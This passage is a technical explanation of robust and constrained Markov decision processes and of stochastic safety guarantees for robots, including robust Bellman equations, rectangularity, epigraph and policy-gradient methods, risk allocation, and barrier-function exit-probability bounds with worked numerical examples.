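Max-min planning finds the worst model for each policy separately, so the worst model can differ between policies. A slippery stairwell is the worst case for a robot that takes the stairs but is irrelevant to one that takes the corridor.

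An ordinary MDP can be solved with the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state to the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust version replaces that average with the lowest average that the set allows:

$$V(s) \;=\; \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \,\in\, U_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

Here $U_{s,a}$ is the set of possible distributions over next states after action $a$ in state $s$.

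Suppose an action succeeds with probability $p$, where $p$ is between 0.8 and 1.0. Success leads to a state worth 10 and failure to a state worth 0, with no immediate reward or discounting. The expected value is $10p$, which is lowest at $p = 0.8$, so the robust value of the action is 8. Using the nominal probability of 0.9 would give 9. If a second action is certain to lead to a state worth 8.5, the nominal planner takes the first action and the robust planner takes the second. The worst-case probability depends on which outcome is bad, so it would be 1.0 if failure led to the better state.

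The algorithm starts with any guess for $V$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, 50 rounds reduce it to at most about half a percent of its initial size. Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005), and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), developed this approach.

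### Why the shape of the set matters

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. The result is correct if the set of models contains every combination of these separate worst cases, but otherwise it can be wrong.

For example, suppose a robot must cross two stretches of corridor to collect a reward of 10. A cleaner mops one stretch each evening, and the designer does not know which. The robot gets across a wet stretch with probability 0.8 and always gets across a dry one. The set contains two models, one for each stretch that could be wet. In both, the robot gets through with probability 0.8, so the true worst-case value is 8. The Bellman equation uses 0.8 at both stretches and returns 6.4, the value for a corridor that is wet throughout, which neither model describes.

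Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, the designer specifies a set $U_{s,a}$ of transition distributions for each state and action, and the uncertainty set $U$ consists of all the models that take one distribution from each. The worst choice for one state-action pair then does not restrict the worst choice for another, so dynamic programming can work backwards one state at a time.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem introduced a weaker condition, $s$-rectangularity, in their 2013 paper on robust MDPs. The worst case is still separate for each state, but the distributions for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. The Bellman equation then has to consider all the action probabilities in a state together:

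$$V(s) \;=\; \max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\; \min_{P_s \in U_s} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_s(s' \mid a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

Grand-Clément's introductory notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), illustrate the difference with a small MDP. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$; otherwise, each leads to a bad state. Suppose $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1 but must be the same for both actions. An agent that always takes the same action may have no chance of reaching the good state on its first move. An agent that tosses a fair coin reaches it with probability $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$, whatever $p$ is. An $(s,a)$-rectangular set would let both actions fail at once, so tossing a coin would guarantee nothing. The $s$-rectangular set is less pessimistic here, but the agent benefits only if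 it randomises.

Grand-Clément also relates robust MDPs to two-player games in which an imaginary opponent picks the transition probabilities. In the $(s,a)$-rectangular case, the opponent moves after seeing the agent's action. In the $s$-rectangular case, the two choose at the same time, so randomising can help the agent. Both cases can be solved efficiently by adapting the classical algorithms for ordinary MDPs.

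### What happens without rectangularity

Wiesemann and colleagues proved that if the set of models can have any shape, even computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard. If the set is a short list, the designer can compute that value by evaluating the policy under each model in turn. But *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard with a finite set of models. With a discount factor of 0.9 and costs of at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost is at most 10, and the result applies to every margin of error below about 3.6.

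They also built an example with three states and only two models on which gradient methods, which improve a policy through many small changes, fail. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1. At the first policy, any small change towards the second in one state lowers the cost under one model but raises it by more under the other. The worst-case cost therefore rises, and a gradient method that starts at the first policy never leaves it. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) similarly shows that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard and that a search over randomised policies can get stuck at local optima.

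This is awkward because real uncertainty is often not rectangular. For example, the designer may not know how slippery the robot's wheels are, and that same unknown number affects every stretch of floor. The designer can replace the true set with a larger rectangular one that contains it. The inequality at the start of the section still holds, so the constraint is safe, but the agent must also guard against combinations that cannot occur, such as two wet stretches on the same evening.

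### Adding a worst-case constraint

A robust constrained MDP combines the robust objective with a worst-case constraint. Write $R_U(\pi)$ for the lowest expected reward of $\pi$ under any model in $U$, and $C_U(\pi)$ for its highest expected constraint cost. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\; R_U(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_U(\pi) \le d.$$

With several constraints, each has its own $C_U$ and its own threshold.

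Dynamic programming solves rectangular robust MDPs and linear programming solves constrained MDPs, but neither method suits robust constrained MDPs, as Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) explain in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. Under a constraint, the best decision in a state can depend on how much cost the policy incurs elsewhere, so dynamic programming cannot choose the action in each state separately. The linear program for constrained MDPs does not apply because a policy has no single occupancy measure when there are many models.

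If there is a single constraint and the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, checking whether a feasible policy exists is still easy. The designer ignores the reward, uses robust dynamic programming to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, and compares that cost with $d$. This does not work with more than one constraint, because the policy that minimises one cost may violate the constraint on another. Kitamura and colleagues proved in a 2026 paper that the feasibility check is then NP-hard, even for $(s,a)$-rectangular sets.

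### Why Lagrange multipliers fail

The Lagrangian method works in an ordinary constrained MDP because reward and cost share one model, so for a fixed $\lambda$ the designer can treat $r - \lambda c$ as a single reward. In the robust problem, $R_U$ and $C_U$ can have different worst models. A designer who merges reward and cost anyway, and takes the worst model for the combination, gets a number that is too optimistic:

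$$\min_{M \in U} E_{\pi,M}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t - \lambda C\Big] \;\ge\; R_U(\pi) - \lambda\, C_U(\pi).$$

The left side has to use one model for both terms, while the right side takes the worst for each.

The method also depends on strong duality. For each $\lambda$, the dual problem finds the policy with the best penalised reward, then chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises this reward. Strong duality means the result equals the best reward of any feasible policy. It holds for ordinary constrained MDPs under mild conditions, but Ma and colleagues give a two-state example in which it fails for robust constrained MDPs.

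The example can be read as a machine that is either producing or undergoing service. It earns 1 for each step of production, and the constraint requires a minimum discounted number of service steps, with discount factor $\gamma = 0.5$. While producing, the machine can request service, but the designer knows only that a request succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of service, production resumes. The worst case for output is 0.75, because the machine then spends more time out of production, while the worst case for service is 0.25.

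Let $x$ be the probability that the machine requests service at a production step, and $q$ the resulting probability that it goes into service. Solving the two-state model gives

$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.25q}, \qquad \text{service} = \frac{2q}{2+q}.$$

Guaranteed output uses $q = 0.75x$ and guaranteed service uses $q = 0.25x$. If $v$ is the guaranteed service, eliminating $x$ gives a guaranteed output of $(2-v)/(1+v)$.

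Suppose the designer requires $v \ge 1/9$. The best stationary policy requests service with probability $8/17$, about 47% of the time, and guarantees an output of 1.70. The dual problem gives 1.727 because the curve $(2-v)/(1+v)$ lies below the straight line between its endpoints. On such a curve, output plus any multiplier times service is largest at an endpoint, so the Lagrangian method selects either never requesting service or always requesting it, and no multiplier yields the 47% policy. Never requesting service violates the constraint, while always requesting it guarantees twice the required service but lowers output to 1.45. If the success probability were known, the curve would be the straight line $2 - v$ and there would be no gap.

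Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap, 21/22, for a required service level of 1. But no policy can guarantee a service level above 2/9, so that problem has no feasible policy. At a required level of 1/9, their example has a smaller but genuine gap.

A wider class of policies can close the gap. If the machine tosses a fair coin once, before the first step, and then either always or never requests service, it guarantees an average output of 1.727 and average service of exactly 1/9. Ma and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality in 2024 for a different policy space, which Ganguly and colleagues describe as ensembles of learned policies. With the coin toss, however, half of all machines get no service at all, and supporters of almost-sure constraints object to this kind of averaging.

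Even when strong duality holds, the correct multiplier may not be enough to find the best policy. Kitamura and colleagues (2024) describe a problem with two models, one worst for the task and the other worst for the constraint. At a certain poor policy, switching to the better action improves the task under the first model but increases the constraint cost under the second. The two effects cancel in the Lagrangian, so a gradient method gets stuck there. This policy can be worse than the best one by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$, which is about 1.7 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and the total task cost is between 0 and 10.

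### The epigraph method, step by step

The same paper proposes an algorithm that uses no multipliers. It is named after the epigraph form, a standard optimisation trick that moves the objective into the constraints. Kitamura and colleagues minimise a task cost, but the steps are the same for maximising a reward.

The first step is to set a target $y$ for the guaranteed reward and ask whether any policy can reach it while satisfying the constraint. The target then acts as one more constraint.

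For this target, an inner loop looks for the policy that minimises the largest shortfall:

$$\Delta_y(\pi) \;=\; \max\big\{\, y - R_U(\pi),\;\; C_U(\pi) - d \,\big\}.$$

With more constraints, the maximum has more terms. Some feasible policy reaches the target if and only if the smallest possible $\Delta_y$ is zero or less.

The outer loop adjusts the target by bisection. This works because raising the target never reduces the smallest shortfall. Each round tries the midpoint of the range, then raises the target if the midpoint is reachable and lowers it if not, halving the range.

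The stairwell robot has a slip probability between 0.5% and 2%, and its expected cost must not exceed 0.1. If it takes the stairs with probability $x$ and the corridor otherwise, it earns $7 + 3x$ on average and its worst-case expected cost is $0.2x$. The search over targets from 0 to 10 begins as follows.

| Target reward | Best share of trips by the stairs | Smallest possible shortfall | Result |
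|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | −0.100 | Reachable, so raise the target |
| 7.5 | 19% | −0.063 | Reachable, so raise the target |
| 8.75 | 58% | 0.016 | Not reachable, so lower the target |
| 8.125 | 38% | −0.023 | Reachable, so raise the target |
| 8.4375 | 48% | −0.004 | Reachable, so raise the target |

The targets converge to 8.5, which the robot reaches when it takes the stairs on half of its trips.

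The inner problem in this example is easy because it has only one unknown. In general, the algorithm solves it with a gradient method. At each step it computes the worst-case value of every term in $\Delta_y$, picks the largest, changes the policy slightly in the direction that reduces that term, and keeps the best policy so far. Kitamura and colleagues expected this to avoid the cancelling effects in the Lagrangian, because the algorithm follows one gradient at a time instead of adding them. They claimed that it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, with violations of at most $\varepsilon$, after a number of worst-case evaluations that grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

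According to an erratum to the paper, this main result is incorrect. The proof assumed that choosing the best gradient from a list is as good as choosing the best average of gradients on the list, which the erratum disproves with a small example. One player picks $-1$ or $1$, a second player picks any number from $-1$ to $1$, and the first player pays the second the product. The second player can always win 1 by matching the first player's number. But if the first player may also pick averages of $-1$ and $1$, they can pick 0 and pay nothing. In the algorithm, two terms of $\Delta_y$ can tie for the largest and pull the policy in different directions. An average of their gradients can then be zero at a poor policy, much as in the Lagrangian.

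The 2026 NP-hardness result covers robust constrained MDPs with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can efficiently find a near-optimal policy in every case, so a better proof could not establish the claim in full. The epigraph form is still correct, and so is the outer search, provided that another method solves the inner problem accurately.

The experiments in the 2024 paper are also still evidence about typical problems. Kitamura and colleagues generated random problems with five constraints and chose the thresholds so that a feasible policy existed. They tested the methods on a set of five models, a KL set around a single model, and a single known model, with ten random seeds each. The epigraph method quickly found a feasible policy with a low task cost in all three. The Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy for the KL set, and a version that averaged its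 past policies failed for the set of five models. Random problems may contain few of the traps that the hardness proof relies on.

### Two methods without an outer search

In 2025, Ganguly and colleagues proposed robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), and Ma and colleagues proposed rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO). Neither method uses Lagrange multipliers or bisection. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the error the designer accepts, and $c$ is the diameter of the uncertainty set, meaning the largest total-variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two models in it.

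| Method | Shortfall in task performance | Constraint violation | Iterations | Status or main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epigraph search | At most $\varepsilon$ | At most $\varepsilon$ | About $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | Claim now known to be false |
| RNPG with a known margin | At most $\varepsilon$ | None | About $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Optimal policy beats the limit by a known amount |
| RNPG without a margin | At most $\varepsilon$ | At most $\varepsilon$ | About $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | Narrow set, one policy best from every state |
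| RRPO | $\varepsilon$ plus a multiple of $c$ | $\varepsilon$ plus a multiple of $c$ | About $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Every policy visits every state often enough |

RNPG replaces the search over targets with a single fixed scale $\lambda$. If $F_U(\pi)$ is the worst-case task cost, the algorithm minimises

$$\max\big\{\, F_U(\pi)/\lambda,\;\; C_U(\pi) - d \,\big\}.$$

Task cost is never negative, so for any feasible policy the first term is larger and the algorithm reduces task cost. If a policy violates the constraint by more than $F_U(\pi)/\lambda$, the second term is larger and the algorithm reduces the violation. A larger $\lambda$ lowers this threshold. Task cost is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so setting $\lambda = 2/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ keeps the first term at most $\varepsilon/2$. If a feasible policy exists, the policy that minimises the whole expression therefore violates the constraint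 by at most $\varepsilon/2$.

To remove the remaining violation, Ganguly and colleagues add a margin $\xi$ to the second term. Their theorem then assumes that the optimal policy satisfies every constraint with at least $\xi$ to spare. If the optimal policy has room to spare, so do all policies close to it, which makes it a local optimum of the robust problem without constraints. The 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues shows that for $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, a local optimum is also a global one as long as a run can start in any state. The optimal policy would then still be optimal if the designer dropped the constraints. The theorem guaranteeing no violations therefore does not apply when safety and performance conflict.

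Both versions of the theorem also need a narrow uncertainty set, in which every model gives each transition a probability less than $1/\gamma$ times the nominal one. If the nominal slip probability is 1%, the set can include true values only up to about 1.1% when $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 1.01% when $\gamma = 0.99$. Finally, the theorem assumes that a single policy minimises the combined expression from every starting state. Unless P = NP, these assumptions must exclude the hard problems in the 2026 proof.

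Ganguly and colleagues did not enforce the assumptions in their experiments and used $\lambda = 50$ throughout. One test was a random problem with 15 states and 20 actions. Another was a river with six islands, where a swimmer earns rewards only at the two banks and the danger increases towards one of them. In the river problem, only RNPG found a feasible policy. In the random problem, RNPG and the epigraph method both found one, and RNPG earned more reward. A variant of RNPG that restricts policy changes using ordinary squared distance instead of KL divergence sometimes broke the limit in the river problem and earned less than RNPG in the random problem.

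RNPG was also faster, taking 49 to 177 seconds across four test problems, compared with 191 to 454 seconds for the epigraph method with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 290 to 620 seconds with $\gamma = 0.995$. Ganguly and colleagues report a single time per problem for RNPG and don't state which discount factor it used, so the comparison at 0.995 may overstate its advantage. They add that bisection is fragile when the worst-case estimates are noisy, because one error about whether a target is reachable permanently sends the search into the wrong half of the range.

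RRPO also uses a target, but adjusts it as it runs. At each iteration, it estimates the worst-case reward and constraint values of the current policy. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, the algorithm improves that constraint. If the constraints are within tolerance but the reward is well below the target, it improves the reward. If both are acceptable, it saves the policy and resets the target to that policy's reward. The improvement step multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's estimated worst-case value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

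The theorem for RRPO assumes accurate worst-case estimates and a minimum probability of visiting every state under every policy's worst model. More iterations reduce one part of the error, but the part proportional to $c$ remains. An earlier version of the paper omitted this part, a mistake discovered in discussion during peer review. The correction matters because Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm trained only on the nominal model should satisfy the same kind of bound. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RRPO is safer than ignoring the uncertainty, and the case for RRPO depends on the experiments.

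Those experiments do favour it. Besides the grid, Ma and colleagues used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill. They added a cost for every step at which the car goes too fast and raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003 for the worst case. With normal gravity, both RRPO and the non-robust algorithm learned to reach the goal. With stronger gravity, RRPO broke the speed limit much less. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a limit on energy use, a robust method without the constraint scored highest but exceeded the limit. RRPO stayed within it and scored higher than a robust Lagrangian method.

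If the set is rectangular, a designer can check whether a finished policy is safe over it without relying on any of these convergence theorems, because computing $C_U(\pi)$ for a fixed policy is an ordinary dynamic programming problem. The designer can therefore run any of the algorithms and check the result. A policy that passes has the full worst-case guarantee, though it may earn less than the best feasible policy. If every policy the algorithms return fails and there are several constraints, the designer usually cannot tell whether a feasible policy exists.

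## The case for a stated, non-zero risk

Worst-case planning gives every disturbance in its range the same weight, however unlikely. Suppose an uneven floor pushes a robot sideways by up to 1 cm at each of 100 steps. The pushes are independent, every size and direction is equally likely, and the robot does not correct for them. If every push went the same way at full strength, the robot would end up a metre off course, so a worst-case planner has to leave a metre of clearance. But the pushes mostly cancel, and fewer than one run in a million drifts more than 30 cm towards a given wall. A planner who accepts that risk can take the robot 70 cm closer to the wall.

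Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, make the same objection to worst-case methods in control theory. These methods guard against adversarial disturbances, which are uncommon in practice, and the resulting controllers are often too cautious. Methods that use the distribution of disturbances provide no absolute guarantee, but their level of safety falls gradually as the noise grows.

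There may also be no largest disturbance to plan for. Gaussian noise, a common model of sensor error, can take any value. A designer who ignores errors beyond four standard deviations still accepts a risk without stating it, because each step has a 0.006% chance of a larger error, and the chance of at least one over 1,000 steps is about 6%.

Stated risks are also easier to compare than worst-case guarantees. A hospital can rank two robots by their chance of violating a safety constraint in an hour's work, but two worst-case guarantees that cover different ranges of disturbance have no common scale.

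### Exit probability

Let $S$ be the safe set and $x_k$ the state after $k$ steps. The exit probability over a horizon $H$ is

$$P_{\text{exit}}(H, x_0) = P(x_k \notin S \text{ for some } k \le H).$$

Control theorists usually call the probability that the robot leaves the set $S$ within $K$ steps the $K$-step exit probability. If leaving $S$ is the violation, this equals the violation probability $P_\pi(V)$, so a limit on it is a chance constraint. It depends on the starting state, and a run counts as an exit even if the robot later returns to $S$.

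The horizon has to be finite because a system with unbounded noise eventually leaves any bounded safe set with probability one (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*).

### Per-step risk and mission risk

A controller acts one step at a time, while the designer cares about the whole mission. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mission risk the designer accepts, and $\delta$ a limit on the risk at each step. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, relate the two. Suppose that from any safe state the robot has a probability of at most $\delta$ of leaving the safe set on the next step. The probability of completing the mission safely is the product of the probabilities of surviving each step, given survival so far. Each factor is at least $1-\delta$, so the product is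 at least $(1-\delta)^H$. The mission risk therefore stays within $\varepsilon$ if

$$(1-\delta)^H \ge 1-\varepsilon, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^{1/H}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $H = 1{,}000$, this gives $\delta \le 1 - 0.99^{0.001}$, or about one failure in 100,000 steps. A robot that takes three steps a second completes 1,000 steps in under six minutes, so even a short mission requires a failure rate this low.

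The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, gives almost the same answer, $\delta = \varepsilon/H = 0.00001$. The exact formula gives 0.00001005, half a percent more. The gap widens as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 50\%$, the exact formula gives 0.00069 per step and the union bound gives 0.0005.

The union bound holds however the steps depend on each other. Suppose a part is certain to fail exactly once in ten steps, at a step chosen uniformly at random. Each step then has a 10% chance of failure, and multiplying as if the steps were independent gives a mission risk of $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The union bound gives 100%, which is the true risk. The product formula fails here because the risk given survival so far rises from 10% on the first step to 100% on the tenth.

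### Risk allocation

By the union bound, any step risks $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_H$ that add up to at most $\varepsilon$ keep the total risk within $\varepsilon$. The step risks need not be equal, and an uneven division often allows a better plan.

Suppose a robot is allowed a total collision risk of 1% on a ten-step trip, and its position error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 cm. At one step, a bed leaves only 5 cm of clearance, while the other nine steps have plenty of room. If the designer divides the risk equally, each step gets 0.1%, which requires 6.2 cm of clearance, so the robot cannot pass the bed. If the designer instead allows 0.91% at the bed and 0.01% at each other step, the total is still 1%, but the robot needs only 4.7 cm at the bed and 7.4 cm elsewhere, so it can complete the trip.

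Ono and Williams automated this in 2008 with an algorithm called iterative risk allocation. It starts with a division of the risk among the steps and finds the best plan for that division. Some steps in that plan will have more clearance than their share of the risk requires. The algorithm moves some of their unused risk to the steps where the constraint is tight, then plans again.

In a 2015 paper on space exploration, Ono, Pavone and colleagues replaced the chance constraint with a limit on the expected number of violations and used a Lagrange multiplier to penalize each one. Dynamic programming then divides the risk without a separate allocation step, because a unit of risk carries the same penalty everywhere and the planner takes risk where it gains most. They tested the method on simulated planetary landings. The method is conservative because it relies on Boole's inequality, but only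 slightly so when violations are rare and do not cluster.

### Discrete-time barrier functions

A controller that waits until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set may react too late. Control barrier functions make the robot slow down earlier. Agrawal and Sreenath extended them from continuous time to systems that move in steps in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is negative outside the safe set and zero or positive inside it, such as the distance to the edge of a stairwell. This function measures how much room is left, unlike the barrier function of Castellano and colleagues, which takes only the values 0 and $-\infty$.

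Without noise, the controller must choose actions that satisfy

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge \alpha\, h(x_k), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, a robot 50 cm from the edge may move to 45 cm, then to 40.5 cm, and so on without ever crossing it. Setting $\alpha = 0$ requires only that the next state be safe, and $\alpha = 1$ forbids any approach. In practice, the condition often serves as a safety filter that replaces another controller's proposed action with the closest action that meets the condition.

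With unbounded noise, no action can meet the condition for every disturbance, so the 2023 paper by Cosner and colleagues requires it only on average:

$$E[h(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \ge \alpha\, h(x_k).$$

The average value of $h$ can differ from its value at the average position. In a corridor a metre wide, let $h = 0.25 - y^2$, where $y$ is the distance from the centre line in metres. If the robot's next position is centred on that line with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, then $h$ is 0.25 at the average position but 0.24 on average. This gap is an instance of Jensen's inequality, and a filter that ignores it overestimates how safe the robot is.

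### The Ville bound

The condition on the average yields a limit on the exit probability through Ville's inequality, a result from 1939. Let $W_k$ be a quantity that is never negative and whose expected next value is never above its current value (a nonnegative supermartingale). A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is an example. For any level $w > 0$,

$$P(W_k > w \text{ for some } k) \le \frac{W_0}{w}.$$

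To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the money exceeds $w$. The average final amount is at most $W_0$. The runs that exceed $w$ contribute at least $w$ times their probability to that average, so their probability is at most $W_0/w$.

To apply this to the robot, assume that $h$ never exceeds some value $h_{\max}$, that $0 < \alpha < 1$, and define

$$W_k = \alpha^{-H} h_{\max} - \alpha^{-k} h(x_k).$$

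For $k \le H$ this is never negative, because $\alpha^{-H} \ge \alpha^{-k}$ and $h_{\max} \ge h(x_k)$. Its expected next value is at most its current value, because the condition on the average gives $\alpha^{-(k+1)} E[h(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \ge \alpha^{-k} h(x_k)$. If the robot leaves the safe set, $h(x_k)$ is negative and $W_k$ exceeds $\alpha^{-H} h_{\max}$. Taking that value as $w$ gives

$$P_{\text{exit}}(H, x_0) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha^{-H} h_{\max} - h(x_0)}{\alpha^{-H} h_{\max}} \;=\; 1 - \alpha^H\, \frac{h(x_0)}{h_{\max}}.$$

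This bound is often weak. With $\alpha = 0.99$ and 100 steps, it is 63% even if the robot starts in the safest possible state. It also contains no measure of the noise, so a robot on a dry floor gets the same figure as one on a wet floor if both meet the condition with the same $\alpha$. Finally, the bound requires $h$ to have an upper limit, but the distance to an obstacle has no upper limit in open space.

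### The Freedman bound

In the 2024 paper, Cosner and colleagues replace Ville's inequality with one that Freedman published in 1975. They drop the upper limit on $h$ and make two other assumptions. At each step, $h$ may fall short of its expected value by at most $b$, and its variance, given the current state, is at most $\sigma^2$. Let $m = \alpha^H h(x_0)$, and define $\ell = m/b$ and $v = \sigma^2 H / b^2$. Then

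$$P_{\text{exit}}(H, x_0) \;\le\; \left(\frac{v}{\ell + v}\right)^{\ell + v} e^{\ell}.$$

The proof first subtracts the expected change in $h$ at each step, so that the controller's deliberate moves do not count as noise. This leaves a sum of random deviations with mean zero. After division by $b$, no deviation towards danger is larger than 1, and the total variance is at most $v$. The robot can leave the safe set only if the sum reaches $\ell$, and Freedman's inequality bounds the probability of that. If the controller instead lets the expected value of $h$ fall by at most $c$ per step, the same bound holds with $m = h(x_0) - cH$.

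The bound holds for every noise distribution consistent with $b$ and $\sigma^2$, so the designer does not need to know the exact distribution. This also gives some of the protection against model error that worst-case planners want.

Cosner and colleagues prove that their bound is at least as tight as the Ville bound if

$$m\,b \ge \sigma^2 H \qquad\text{and}\qquad m \le h_{\max} - 2.59\,b.$$

The noise must be small relative to the starting margin, and that margin must not be too close to its maximum. For $h_{\max} = 10$, $H = 100$, $b = 1$ and $m = 5$, the two bounds on the exit probability are as follows.

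| $\sigma$ | Freedman bound | Ville bound | Both conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 50% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 10% | 50% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 31% | 50% | No |
| 0.5 | 63% | 50% | No |

The third row shows that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With the most noise, the Ville bound is better.

Long horizons weaken the Freedman bound when $\alpha$ is below 1, because $m$ shrinks at every step. One of the paper's simulations multiplies a number by 0.99 at each step and adds a disturbance between −1 and 1. Starting from zero, the number could fall as low as −63 after 100 steps and −98 after 400. For uniform disturbances, a version of the Freedman bound gives a probability of falling below −50 of at most 0.02% within 100 steps and at most 98% within 400, although the number's standard deviation after 400 steps is only about 4. Cosner and colleagues acknowledge that the bound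 is not always tight.

### A walking robot

The main test in the 2024 paper simulates a two-legged robot walking past a round obstacle. The robot is modelled as an inverted pendulum whose centre of mass stays at a constant height, and the controller chooses where to place each foot. Random disturbances, uniformly distributed up to a limit $d_{\max}$, affect position and velocity. The Ville bound does not apply because $h$, the distance to the obstacle, has no upper limit.

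Cosner and colleagues ran 5,000 trials at three steps a second, varying the disturbance limit $d_{\max}$ and $\alpha$. They compared the Freedman bound with the share of trials that hit the obstacle, and calculated the earliest time at which worst-case disturbances could cause a collision. For this model they derived $b = \tfrac{5}{3} d_{\max}$ and $\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\max}^2$, so a designer can work out the bound from the disturbance limit alone.

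Suppose the disturbance limit is 3 cm, the robot starts a metre from the obstacle, and $\alpha = 1$, so that the robot may not come closer on average. Then $b$ is 5 cm. If $h$ fell short by 5 cm at every step, the robot could hit the obstacle at step 21, after seven seconds, so the worst-case calculation gives no guarantee from then on. The Freedman bound on the probability of a collision in the first 100 steps, about 33 seconds, is 0.02%. The bound rises to 9% if the robot starts half a metre away.

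This difference is the paper's strongest evidence for using a stated, non-zero risk, because both calculations use the same disturbance limit. But the simulated disturbances satisfy the theorem's assumptions by design, and those on a real robot might not. The model is also much simpler than a physical robot, and Cosner and colleagues leave hardware tests to later work.

### Probabilistic barrier functions and newer bounds

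A condition on the average of $h$ ignores whatever else the designer knows about the noise. Mestres and colleagues instead limit the probability of a bad step directly. In each safe state, the controller must have an action for which

$$P\big(h(x_{k+1}) \ge \alpha\, h(x_k)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

If it always takes such an action, the mission is safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$.

Checking this probability exactly requires the full distribution of the noise, so Mestres and colleagues derive four stricter conditions that need less information. The conditions concern the quantity $\Delta = h(x_{k+1}) - \alpha h(x_k)$. The Markov condition uses the mean of $\Delta$ and an upper limit on it. The Cantelli condition uses the mean and variance, and requires the mean to be at least $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations above zero. The Hoeffding condition replaces the mean with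 an average over sampled disturbances plus a margin for error. The scenario condition requires an action that keeps $\Delta$ non-negative for every disturbance in the sample.

They compared these methods on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor one metre wide, with Gaussian sideways noise. Each method had 400 runs of 20 steps. The table also includes a controller that uses only the condition on the average.

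| Condition | Information used | Noise level at which it becomes infeasible | Milliseconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | Mean and upper limit | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| Cantelli | Mean and variance | 0.16 | 3.8 |
| Hoeffding | 3,252 samples | 0.13 | 3.9 |
| Scenario | 113 samples | 0.21 | 80 |
| Average only | Mean | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The controller that used only the average tolerated the most noise, but it was the only one of the five that did not reach the required level of safety. In general, the conditions that led to fewer violations became infeasible at lower noise levels, so the designer still has to trade safety against feasibility.

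However, Mestres and colleagues required a very low level of safety. They set $\delta = 0.1$, which guarantees safety in only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of runs. At that level, the Cantelli condition requires a margin of 3 standard deviations. For the 1,000-step mission above, with $\delta = 0.00001$, it requires 316. If the designer knew that $\Delta$ was Gaussian, 4.3 would be enough. A designer who can justify an assumption about the shape of the noise can therefore guarantee a low mission risk much more easily.

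They also tested the Hoeffding filter on a real four-legged robot crossing a slanted ramp covered with slippery plates. The robot consistently left the safe area both without a filter and with one that ignored noise. With the Hoeffding filter, which used disturbances recorded over 5,000 steps, it stayed inside in four runs out of five. Five runs are too few to estimate the risk, since a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99% is consistent with these results.

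*Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) improves the Ville bound itself by replacing the straight-line function of $h$ in the derivation with any nonnegative function $\Phi$ that decreases as $h$ rises and whose expected value does not increase from step to step. If $\Phi$ does not depend on time, the exit probability is at most $\Phi(h(x_0))/\Phi(0)$.

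An exponential function shows how much this can help. Suppose a robot moves away from a wall by 1 cm per step on average, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 cm. If $h$ is the distance to the wall in centimetres, $\Phi(h) = e^{-h/2}$ meets the requirement. If the robot starts 20 cm away, its probability of ever reaching the wall is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%. This bound holds for any horizon because the safe region is unbounded, so the robot can keep moving away.

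### The severity of violations

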